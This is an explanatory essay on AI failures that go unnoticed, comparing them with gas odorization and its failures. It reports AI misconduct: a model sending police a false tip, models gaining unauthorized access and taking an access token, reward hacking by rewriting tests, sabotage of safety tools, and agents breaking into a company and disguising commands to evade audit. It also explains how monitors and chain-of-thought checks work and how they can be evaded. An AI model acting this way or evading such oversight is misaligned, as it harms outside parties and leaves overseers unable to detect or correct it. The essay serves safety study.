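# Engineering AI failures to be conspicuous rather than silent

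## What is a silent AI failure?

An AI system fails silently when it does something wrong and its output or behavior still looks normal to whoever relies on it. A conspicuous failure produces a signal that an observer can notice without already knowing what went wrong. Engineers sometimes make silent failures conspicuous. Natural gas has no smell, so suppliers add one that lets people notice a leak without instruments. Whether AI developers can do something similar is an open research question. It began to matter in practice when companies started letting language models, programs that produce text and increasingly operate other software, act on the internet with nobody watching each step.

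### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicides. Anthropic, which develops this small, fast, commercially available language model, was running an automated test. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though the page gave no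 description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

The message was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic did not know either until September 28, when staff came across the evidence in the company's own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police department says Anthropic notified it on October 7, while Anthropic gives the date as October 8. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar cases and calls their real-world impact "minimal".

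The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The submission went undiscovered for 72 days, and another nine passed before the call to the police. Faster reporting could have shortened the delay by about a week. The other ten weeks passed because nothing about the failure drew anyone's attention to it.

A warning signal is something observable that accompanies a failure and is much rarer without one. The logs had recorded everything from the first minute, but they weren't a warning signal because every run leaves a log, whether it goes well or badly. The spam mark came closer, but it indicated only that the message looked like junk, and it made the tip harder to notice.

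An earlier case at the same company went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July, but the scan had missed a batch of transcripts. The fourth incident, which dated from January, came to light only in August, while staff were assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic says Claude did not try to conceal evidence of what it had done in any of the four incidents, so a failure can stay silent for months even without concealment.

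### Fail-stop machines and unsignalled failures

Computer engineers had terms for this long before language models. In *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider described an ideal machine that, when a fault occurs, halts before it can make a wrong change to its data. It loses the contents of its working memory, but its permanent storage stays intact, and the other machines in the system can tell that it has stopped. Whoever programs those other machines then has to plan only for a machine that stops, not for one that keeps running and sends out wrong values. Because real processors keep running after a fault, Schlichting and Schneider proposed approximating the ideal by running the same program on several processors, comparing the results, and halting the whole group when they disagree. This works as long as no more than a chosen number of the processors fail together.

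Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and colleagues set out the wider scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). In their terms a fault is a cause, such as a flaw in a program; an error is the wrong internal state that the fault brings about; and a failure is the moment when the service the user receives departs from correct service. They call a failure signalled when some checking mechanism in the system warns the user of it, and unsignalled otherwise. The checking mechanism can itself go wrong in two ways, by warning when nothing has failed or by staying quiet when something has. A silent failure, as the term is used here, is close to their unsignalled failure. (Readers of that literature will also meet "fail-silent" systems, which is nearly the opposite: a fail-silent machine produces no output at all once it has failed, and that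 makes it safe.)

The fail-stop idea is hard to apply to a language model. Comparing processors works because each input has one correct result, and because independent hardware faults seldom produce the same wrong one. A model asked twice to do something useful on a webpage may do two different things, both acceptable. Two copies of the same model also share any flaws from their training, so they may well make the same mistake. And the run that produced the false tip on July 18 had no computational fault for a check to catch.

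### How a language model gets its behavior

If the hardware was sound, the flaw must lie in what the model had learned to do, which developers train in stages. A model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a program feeds the network a vast quantity of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the token that actually came next had received probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, including a witness statement, but this stage trains only for plausibility.

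Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically conversations in which an assistant responds the way the developer wants. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a program that tests the model's code, or a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

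The developer's intentions affect this last stage only through the score, and a score can be wrong. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a model that has to repair a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report released with the model, lists this tendency among the things the company checks for and describes it as "finding shortcuts to complete tests". A successful reward hack is almost by definition a silent failure, because the score that should have exposed the bad work looks like a good result.

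Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced before the model answers or acts. It may run to many pages, and the user often sees none of it. The chain of thought is an obvious place to look for failures because it may contain an explicit plan to rewrite the tests.

### Misaligned and degraded behavior

AI systems can fail silently in two ways, and the difference determines how far a comparison with gas holds. In misaligned behavior, the system pursues something other than what people asked of it, and may hide this. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives examples from tests in which models acting as agents altered records, hid a code change, and mislabeled a transcript. In degraded behavior, the system does its job worse than before, or worse than its user believes, but doesn't pursue a different aim.

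In September 2026, the blogger Adrian Saxton spent two days testing whether Claude had read the webpages he asked it about. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports that most of the time it had not. Anthropic's blocklist stopped some requests before they were sent, and some sites refused Claude's requests. CNN's server, for example, returned an error code to Claude but a normal page to an ordinary request. These were informal tests of one tool, but they show how the same failure can be conspicuous or silent. It is conspicuous if Claude tells the user that it couldn't reach the page, and silent if Claude answers fluently anyway, from a search snippet or its training data.

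Only misaligned behavior may work against the signal, and this can happen in two ways. First, a system that pursues its own aim and can represent that someone is checking has a reason to avoid the check whenever being caught would interfere with that aim. Second, even without such reasoning, if developers lower the reward whenever a detector flags an attempt, training favors attempts that the detector doesn't flag, which include both honest work and misconduct that the detector misses. Neither applies to a blocked webpage, which stays blocked in the same way whether or not anyone has built an alarm for it.

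This difference affects how well past test results predict future performance. An alarm for degraded behavior that caught nine in ten failures last month will probably do about as well next month if conditions stay the same. That inference is weaker for misaligned behavior, because the failures can change in response to the alarm. Gas can lose its odor before it reaches a person, but it does not adapt to being smelled. The record of gas warnings is therefore a fair guide to degraded systems but an optimistic one for misaligned systems.

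Researchers have already observed hiding in an experimental model. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* summarizes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which researchers trained the model on real coding environments. The model began to conceal its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

Actual incidents are often harder to classify. In another case from the October report, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. This was misaligned because no one had asked for it, and the data would have looked normal to the researcher whether or not the model tried to hide its source. Anthropic's provisional view of the false tip, which Bot Mutiny quotes,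 is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the false tip was misaligned only in the limited sense that the model did something its developer did not want.

### Monitors, recall and false alarms

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a system's output or reasoning to spot failures. Its recall is the share of failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Judging a monitor requires both numbers, because flagging everything gives perfect recall and flagging nothing gives no false alarms.

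When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than most people expect. Take a million runs that contain 100 failures, and a monitor with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 90 of the failures and 9,999 of the normal runs. Fewer than one flag in a hundred points to anything real. The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds of failure after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

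Here the flag is a strong signal that multiplies the odds by 90, but the odds began at about 1 to 10,000, so they rise only to about 1 to 111.

Anthropic faced a similar problem after it found the fourth security incident and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A crude first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 percent. A person reading one a minute without sleep would need more than 17 years to finish. Claude read them and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

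Recall is harder to measure. Anthropic's first scan found three of the four incidents now known, or 75 percent, but true recall would also count the failures that every search has missed, and nobody knows how many there are. Researchers work around this by planting failures and counting how many the monitor catches, which gives a true recall for that kind of failure. Anthropic also says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report when the company tested it on them, but this shows perfect recall only on failures the builders already knew about.

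### By-products, added signals and self-reports

Some failures produce signals that a monitor can detect even though nobody designed them. In the false tip, the model claimed to have seen someone matching a description that the page did not give, so a reader who compared the tip with the page would have seen that something was wrong. Such signals require no extra engineering, but the next failure may not produce any.

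Developers can also add a signal by design, as gas suppliers do with an odorant. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is about as close as current practice comes to a fail-stop processor, and it covers only the listed behaviors. Internet access was part of the task in the Philadelphia test, so such a classifier would have had little to flag.

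A self-report is a statement or flag in which a model discloses its own misbehavior. For example, the model could have ended the July 18 log by disclosing that it had just sent an invented account to a real police form. Self-reports could in principle reveal failures that leave no outward trace, since the model may have information that no observer has. Researchers have begun to train models to produce self-reports, but these depend entirely on the system that has just failed.

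## How does odorized gas warn people, and why does the warning fail?

### From New London to the one-fifth rule

An odorant is already in the gas when a pipe breaks and escapes through the same hole, so it avoids the weakness of a self-report, which comes from the system that has just failed. American gas suppliers have to add an odorant because of a disaster at a school in New London, Texas.

The school stood in an oil and gas field and at first paid a utility about $300 a month for gas. Officials later tapped into an oil company's nearby waste-gas lines to save money, according to Global & Disaster Medicine's *Nearly 300 students in Texas are killed by an explosion*. A faulty pipe connection then let gas collect in a closed space under the building. On March 18, 1937, shortly before the end of the school day, a maintenance worker turned on an electric sander and the gas ignited. The building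 collapsed on the people inside, according to NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Nearly 300 students died. The gas had no smell, so no one had noticed it building up.

The same year, the Texas legislature passed House Bill 1017, which gave the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, the power to write odorization rules, according to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Natural Gas Odorization*. Texas was the first state to require an odorant, and others quickly followed, the American Oil & Gas Historical Society reports.

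The federal rule, section 192.625 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1970. Its current text, in eCFR's *Odorization of gas*, requires gas in a distribution line to be "readily detectable by a person with a normal sense of smell" at one fifth of its lower explosive limit, which is the lowest concentration in air at which it will burn. For natural gas that limit is about 5 percent, so people must be able to smell the gas at 1 percent. For propane the limit is 2.1 percent, and Kenny (2021), in *Odorant Level Verification Regarding Jurisdictional LPG Systems*, calculates that people must be able to smell it at 0.42 percent.

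The factor of five gives people time to get out. If a steady leak would take an hour to bring a sealed room to 5 percent gas, the air would reach 1 percent after about 12 minutes, leaving 48 minutes for someone to smell the gas and leave. A faster leak shortens both periods in proportion.

The rule specifies what a person must be able to smell and lets the company choose the dose. It also requires equipment that adds the odorant evenly, and an odorant that barely dissolves in water and does not harm people or pipes. Companies must sample the gas periodically with an instrument that measures the percentage of gas in air at which the odor becomes readily detectable. Some long-distance transmission lines are exempt, including certain lines that supply factories where the odorant would spoil the product.

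### The odor safety factor

The gas rule compares the concentration that people can smell with the concentration that endangers them. In 1983, Amoore and Hautala made the same comparison for 214 industrial chemicals in *Odor as an Aid to Chemical Safety*, to find which would warn a worker by smell alone. They were interested in smell because measuring instruments were expensive and slow, while a nose continuously samples the air the worker breathes.

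For the danger level they used exposure limits, the airborne concentrations that workers should not exceed, averaged over an eight-hour day and a 40-hour week. For the smell they used the odor threshold, the concentration at which half of attentive people can detect the substance. The ratio of the two is the odor safety factor:

odor safety factor = exposure limit ÷ odor threshold

If the factor is above 1, an attentive person of average sensitivity can smell the substance before it reaches the exposure limit. If it is below 1, anyone who smells the substance has probably already breathed too much of it. Amoore and Hautala sorted the chemicals into five classes by who would notice the smell at that limit.

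| Class | Odor safety factor | Who notices at the exposure limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 550 | more than 90% of distracted people | hydrogen sulfide (1,200), ethyl mercaptan (650) |
| B | 26–550 | 50–90% of distracted people | acetone (57) |
| C | 1–26 | fewer than half of distracted people | ammonia (4.8) |
| D | 0.18–1 | 10–50% of attentive people | benzene (0.85) |
| E | under 0.18 | fewer than 10% of attentive people | carbon monoxide (0.0005) |

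Hydrogen sulfide had an exposure limit of 10 parts per million, and people can smell it at 0.0081, a concentration about 1,200 times lower. That ratio overstates how well the smell warns people, because high concentrations quickly disable the sense of smell. Ammonia, though known for being pungent, has an odor threshold of 5.2 parts per million, only about a fifth of its limit of 25. Carbon monoxide had a limit of 50 parts per million and an odor threshold of 100,000, or a tenth of the air in the room, which would kill anyone before the smell could warn them.

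All these factors use limits that were in force or proposed in 1982. Lowering a limit reduces the factor in proportion. If hydrogen sulfide's limit fell tenfold, its factor would drop to 120 and the gas would move from class A to class B, though its smell would be the same.

The thresholds are also rough. Amoore and Hautala collected 1,054 of them from studies that had no standard method, and the 29 published values for one alcohol differed by a factor of more than a thousand. They averaged the values on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for such a spread, but they had only one measurement for 62 of the chemicals. Errors of that size will not change the conclusion for a chemical with a factor of 1,200 or 0.0005, but they might change it for ammonia, which has a factor of 4.8.

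The one-fifth rule amounts to an odor safety factor of at least five, with the lower explosive limit in place of the exposure limit. On Amoore and Hautala's scale, five is class C, in which most distracted people notice nothing. The comparison slightly understates the warning the rule requires, because "readily detectable" means a stronger smell than one half of people can just make out. But it still raises the question of how much stronger the smell has to be for people who are busy with something else.

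### What people can smell and what they notice

A US government energy laboratory in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, tried to measure this in the 1970s. According to Amoore and Hautala, M. L. Whisman and colleagues tested two propane odorants, ethyl mercaptan and thiophane, under four sets of conditions. In the "directed" test, people knew the experiment was about smell, and their only task was to detect the odor. For the other three, the team drove a mobile laboratory to shopping centers unannounced and recruited people there. In one version, the volunteers had to report anything they saw, felt, heard or smelled. In another, they did not know what the test was about. In the "misdirected" version, the experimenters asked them to read print in dim light and judge the temperature of the room. Each volunteer took one test at one concentration.

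Half of the attentive people detected ethyl mercaptan at 0.17 parts per billion, but half of the distracted people noticed it only at 4.8 parts per billion, 28 times the concentration. For thiophane the figures were 0.35 and 8.7, a ratio of about 24. Amoore and Hautala treated the test on distracted people as the best available model of a factory, where workers are reading charts and doing their jobs. They averaged the two ratios to 26, which became the boundary between classes B and C. For 90 percent of distracted people to notice an odor, its concentration must be about 550 times the detection threshold, because people differ more in what they notice than in what they can detect.

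Brinkman, Goetzinger and colleagues (1982), in *Human Evaluations of Warning Odorants in Propane*, a later paper from the laboratory, reported that previous training and familiarity with the test setting also mattered. The volunteers from the shopping centers were inexperienced, and only the directed tests did not rely on inexperienced people, so the 28-fold ratio probably reflects lack of practice as well as distraction. Amoore and Hautala also had to extrapolate to get the 0.17. On the other hand, both odorants have the smell that the public associates with a gas leak, an advantage most industrial chemicals lack. The exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap of more than tenfold is hard to attribute entirely to these problems.

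The effect on dosing is simple arithmetic. At 1 percent gas in air, each part of gas mixes into a hundred parts of air, so the odorant in the pipe must be a hundred times as concentrated as the odorant that reaches the nose:

0.17 parts per billion ÷ 0.01 = 17 parts per billion in the gas, for half of attentive people

4.8 parts per billion ÷ 0.01 = 480 parts per billion in the gas, for half of distracted people

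If a company added odorant to its gas at 17 parts per billion, an attentive inspector would have an even chance of smelling the gas when it made up 1 percent of the air. Half of distracted people would notice nothing until it reached 28 percent, well above the 5 percent at which the mixture becomes explosive.

Companies add much more than this. Many use between half a pound and a pound of odorant per million cubic feet, according to *Odorant Effectiveness* (Crippen, Hill and colleagues, 2013), a Gas Technology Institute study for the federal pipeline regulator. The most common odorant in natural gas is t-butyl mercaptan, for which this dose is roughly 2,000 to 4,000 parts per billion. If people notice it about as easily as ethyl mercaptan, half of distracted people would notice a leak at 0.1 to 0.2 percent gas, far below the danger level. But even at a normal dose, one distracted person in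 ten would miss the leak until the mixture reached between 2 and 4.5 percent gas, which is close to the explosive limit.

These calculations leave some people out. Amoore and Hautala note that about one person in 500 has no sense of smell. *Smell of danger*, an analysis of propane odorization, objects that laboratory tests generally ignore or exclude people with a poor sense of smell, especially the elderly. It adds that some people who can smell the odorant when told to may not notice or identify it otherwise, and that elderly men are particularly vulnerable. The federal rule has the same gaps, since it protects a person with a "normal" sense of smell and companies check compliance using people who know they are checking for a smell.

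Sleeping people are much harder to warn. Using experiments published in 1931, Amoore and Hautala estimated that waking half of sound sleepers takes about 20,000 times the odor threshold concentration. For ethyl mercaptan, that would be around 3,400 parts per billion in the bedroom air, about the same as in the undiluted gas in the pipe. The estimate is crude, because each data point came from only three to eight sleepers, but the required concentration is so high that a more precise figure would hardly matter. Irritating vapors were far more effective, with allyl alcohol, which stings the nose and eyes, waking half of the sleepers at only three times its odor threshold. The smell of gas can therefore wake almost nobody, and a warning for sleepers would have to use another sense.

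The same difference between detecting and noticing affects tests of AI monitors. When researchers plant failures in transcripts and ask reviewers to find them, they are running a directed test, which measures the recall of people who expect to find something. A reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless actions that morning is more like the misdirected volunteers. The comparison doesn't apply to automated monitors, which check the last transcript as closely as the first.

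### Too little odorant at the source

In the cases discussed so far, the odorant reached the nose at full strength. On July 30, 2010, propane leaked from a storage tank at a condominium complex under construction in Norfolk, Massachusetts, and exploded, killing one person and injuring seven. There seems to have been no smell beforehand.

*Risks Associated With Liquid Petroleum (LP) Gas Odor Fade* (2013), a safety alert from the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, concluded that too little odorant in the tank was "likely a major contributing factor". The propane industry mostly adds odorant with automatic equipment, but in some places people still do it by hand, and the agency pointed to human error there. It recommended checking the dose after every manual injection and calibrating the automatic equipment periodically. The alert also identified a gap in the rules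 for transporting hazardous materials, which required odorant in propane carried in cargo tanks and portable tanks but not in rail tank cars or cylinders.

After the explosion, state, local and federal authorities shut a number of propane plants in the Northeast because their gas had too little odorant or none, according to the trade magazine Oil & Energy. The plants could reopen only after proving that their tanks contained enough. All of a plant's customers had lost the warning at once, and none of them could have known, because propane has no smell without odorant.

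When gas lacks odorant, the alarm fails silently because people smell nothing whether or not there is a leak. The only way to catch this is to test the gas when nothing is leaking, which is why the federal pipeline rule requires periodic sampling. Similarly, an AI monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, just like a working monitor watching a well-behaved model. Researchers can tell the two apart only by planting a failure and checking whether the monitor flags it.

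### New pipe that absorbs the smell

Even correctly dosed gas can lose its odorant on the way to the user, which the industry calls odor fade. It is a different problem from odor masking, in which the odorant arrives but other substances change how it smells. Crippen and colleagues set out how fade happens. Some odorant molecules simply stick to the pipe wall, and some dissolve in liquids that collect in the line or soak into plastic. In steel pipe the main cause is a chemical reaction. New steel has rust on the inside, and rust turns mercaptans into disulfides. If R stands for the rest of the mercaptan molecule, and the water bound up in the rust is left out, the reaction is:

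2 RSH + 3 Fe₂O₃ → RSSR + 2 Fe₃O₄ + H₂O

Disulfides smell weaker than mercaptans and evaporate less readily, so more of them stay on the pipe wall. The gas passes through unchanged, so it is just as explosive.

The reaction slows as the rust is used up. In one test, Crippen and colleagues repeatedly injected liquid t-butyl mercaptan into a used, rusty steel pipe, and by the fourth injection the odorant disappeared at less than a quarter of its initial rate. Gas companies use this effect when they "pickle" a new line by feeding it extra odorant until it stops absorbing any. In field cases Crippen and colleagues reviewed, complete pickling with highly odorized gas took 0.2 to 0.4 milliliters of odorant per square foot of pipe wall.

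Tetrahydrothiophene (the thiophane in the Bartlesville tests) resists oxidation better than any mercaptan, and pickling with it took only 0.05 milliliters per square foot. But it has a weaker smell and gets through soil poorly, which makes it a bad odorant for underground leaks. Since t-butyl mercaptan gets through soil well, many companies use blends as a compromise.

Odor fade is common. In one survey, more than 75 percent of gas companies had experienced it in newly installed steel lines, and in another, 32 percent had seen it in existing pipe. It is also hard to predict. Crippen and colleagues built a computer model of the loss, but no company would let them check it by attaching test pipe to a working system, and only two supplied useful field data. The model predicted more odorant loss than those data showed.

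The best-known accident involving new pipe happened on June 9, 2009, at ConAgra's Slim Jim factory in Garner, North Carolina. A contractor was connecting a gas-fired water heater through a new three-inch steel line that ran more than 120 feet along the roof. To clear the air from the line, workers let gas flow through it into a utility room, on and off, for two and a half hours. They relied mainly on smell to judge when the air was gone and whether the room was safe. More than 200 people not involved in the installation were in that part of the plant. The gas exploded, killing four people and sending 67 to the hospital.

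There is little evidence that odor fade caused the ConAgra explosion, though writers on odor fade often cite it. By the pickling figures above, 120 feet of three-inch pipe could absorb 20 to 40 milliliters of odorant, about what the usual dose puts into tens of thousands of cubic feet of gas, so the new line could have weakened the smell considerably. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Urgent Recommendations* lists odor fade only among the general reasons not to trust one's nose, alongside odor fatigue and differences between people. It also reports that some employees did smell gas. Most of those who went in and out of the utility room weren't seriously concerned, because they knew about the purging and didn't think the smell meant a dangerous concentration.

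Two other accidents on the Board's list are better evidence for fade. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2007, two plumbers purged a gas line into a new hotel and were severely burned when the gas exploded. They said they could not smell the odorized gas as it filled the room. At a food plant in St. Joseph, Missouri, in 2005, gas escaped through an open valve on a new piping system and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 19. Published accounts attributed the lack of warning to lost odorant. The Board concluded that nobody should rely on smell as the sole or primary warning of a gas release.

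### Soil that filters the smell out

In Dallas, the gas company had followed the odorization rules. At 6:38 a.m. on February 23, 2018, an explosion wrecked a house on Espanola Drive, killing one member of the family and injuring the other four. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion* (2021), found that the gas had leaked from a crack in a 71-year-old main and moved through the ground to the house. Digging equipment had probably damaged the pipe in 1995, during sewer work.

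Atmos had odorized its gas in line with federal regulations, but nobody in any of the affected homes smelled it. The NTSB notes that gas loses odorant as it travels through soil. Two other houses on the same block had gas fires or explosions earlier that week, and nobody there smelled gas either. One of those happened at 10:21 a.m., so sleep probably doesn't explain every case, although the later explosion came early in the morning.

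The rule governs gas in the pipe, and companies sample it there. In Dallas, soil removed the odorant after the gas had passed the last point where anyone could sample it, so Atmos could pass every test while the people above the leak had no warning. In *Odor Fade in Natural Gas and Propane* (2021), NIOSH, the federal workplace safety institute, adds concrete, drywall and wood to the materials that remove odorant. It tells firefighters to use gas detectors and not to rely on their sense of smell.

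The two earlier incidents were in effect a second, far more conspicuous warning, since each badly damaged a house and left one person with second-degree burns. Neither the fire department nor Atmos worked out what had caused them. After the second, Atmos searched the area and found 13 leaks that were or could become hazardous, but no employee questioned whether the whole system was sound, and the company did not shut off the main or evacuate the houses. The NTSB partly blamed inadequate procedures for finding leaks in wet weather.

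These accidents don't show how often odorization works, but they are much better evidence of how it fails. When someone smells gas, calls the company and gets the leak repaired, there is no explosion for a federal board to investigate, so the accident record consists almost entirely of the warning's failures. *Odorization of Propane and Natural Gas* (2024), a paper for a process-safety conference, refers to "numerous incidents" in which workers failed to detect odorized gas, but recall can't be estimated without also knowing how many leaks people did detect.

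### Five requirements for a warning

The accidents suggest five requirements for a warning signal that must travel with a hazard. AI systems could meet some of them more easily than gas can.

1. The supplier adds the signal at the source. This protects people who have never heard of the hazard, but it also means that a single mistake can remove the warning for everyone downstream, as at the propane plants in the Northeast. A developer that trains one model and runs many copies of it is in the same position.

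2. The signal cannot be separated from the hazard. Ammonia meets this requirement because the molecule that does the harm is the one that smells. Odorized gas only comes close, since rust and soil can remove the mercaptan and let the methane through. In the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the invented description was part of the failure itself and could not have gone missing. A self-report is a separate piece of text, and a model can leave it out.

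3. People notice the signal well before any harm. Gas allows this because it passes through a harmless concentration on the way to a dangerous one. Many AI failures have no such stage. The false tip was complete the moment the model submitted the form, and there had been no weaker version of it to notice earlier.

4. The signal survives the path to whoever has to act on it, including the part of the path that lies beyond the last routine test. For a language model, that path may include a summary that drops the relevant line, or a user interface that hides the chain of thought.

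5. The signal prompts action. A smell cannot close a valve, so at ConAgra everything depended on how people interpreted it. Software has an advantage here, because a program that detects a failure can also block the action, as Anthropic's classifier does when it flags an escape attempt.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the second and fourth requirements. Rust strips odorant from gas at the same rate whether or not anyone is there to smell it, and most of the loss stops once a company has saturated the pipe wall with odorant. Engineers can measure the problem, treat it and expect the treatment to last. AI has no equivalent lasting treatment, because training against a detector can favor misconduct that the detector misses.

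## Do AI models give themselves away, and what makes the signs disappear?

Language models sometimes describe their own misconduct, although nobody trained them to. In July 2026, OpenAI tested whether several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they looked for the test answers. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that they considered ways to doctor the record and disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined. Yet they discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought.

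This evidence did not work as a warning at the time, because OpenAI recognized the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. But it was available, and nobody had designed it. Whether developers can rely on such evidence depends on why models write it.

### Why models write down what they are doing

Training usually puts much more pressure on a model's answers than on its chain of thought. The scorer is likely to mark down an answer that contains a plan to cheat. But when a model learns to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning, the scorer often checks only the final result and ignores the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies and safety organizations, compares the chain of thought to the activity inside the network. Training shapes both only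 through their contribution to a good final answer, so both may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write incriminating text. It may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning (necessity), or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

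The design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, makes it necessary to write out some intermediate results during long reasoning. To produce a token, a transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have worked out, for this token and for earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. If one pass through the stack can complete ten steps of reasoning, each depending on the last, a plan of 200 such steps has to go through the text at least 19 times.

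Even if this argument is right, people might not be able to understand the text, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. But Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

Written reasoning is much harder to suppress as a signal when a model needs it to do the task than when the model only tends to produce it. A model that needs to write out its reasoning can't stop without losing the ability to do the task, just as ammonia can't lose its smell and still be ammonia. Reasoning that a model only tends to write is more like the odorant added to gas, which can disappear and leave the hazard intact. But while ammonia's smell is fixed, the amount of reasoning a model has to write down shrinks as models learn to do more in a single pass.

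Necessity ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Many harmful acts also take hardly any reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement and submitted a form in Philadelphia, which is easy for a current model, so a monitor looking for the plan behind it would have had to rely on propensity.

### What monitors have caught

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the best-known test of reading a model's reasoning. They used a less capable language model to monitor a stronger model's chain of thought for reward hacking on coding tasks. The monitor caught the hacks with high reliability, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues. It also did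 better than monitors that saw only the outcome of the work, according to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). This is partly because misbehaving models can be blunt in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

Baker and colleagues' result does not show how much of this openness is necessary, and Korbak and colleagues say this is unclear for most such examples. If a model writes "Let's hack" only out of habit, a small change in training could remove the phrase without stopping the hack.

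Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that earlier failures of monitoring had come from tasks the models could do without written reasoning. On such a task, a model may settle on an answer internally and then write a justification that need not mention what decided the answer. The researchers also tested whether a model could hide that it was reasoning about a particular topic when the task did require written reasoning. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitoring in these tests was perfect or close to it.

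*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same laboratory, measured how readable a model's reasoning is when nobody asks it to hide anything. The team took five reasoning models of that year and kept only the hard problems that each had solved. A language model graded every chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. When the team deliberately garbled or cut good chains of thought, the grades dropped, as they should.

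Those scores describe models that are not trying to evade anyone. They also don't rule out a hidden motive, because coverage requires only that the written reasoning be enough to reach the output. A model could choose a supplier out of favoritism, then write a complete and sensible case for that supplier and get full marks.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's actions accurately. It uses three separate kinds of test, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes. In an intervention test, the researchers change the input, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the model. In a process test, the monitor has to find evidence of a valid route to a correct answer. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect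 something that the researchers have labeled independently from the model's actions, such as reward hacking on a coding task that has no honest solution. Guan and colleagues also compare monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything.

The distinction helps reconcile results that seem contradictory. Models revealed a lot in the test Baker and colleagues ran, which Guan and colleagues would call an outcome-property test, while the most discouraging results come from intervention tests.

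### What the reasoning leaves out

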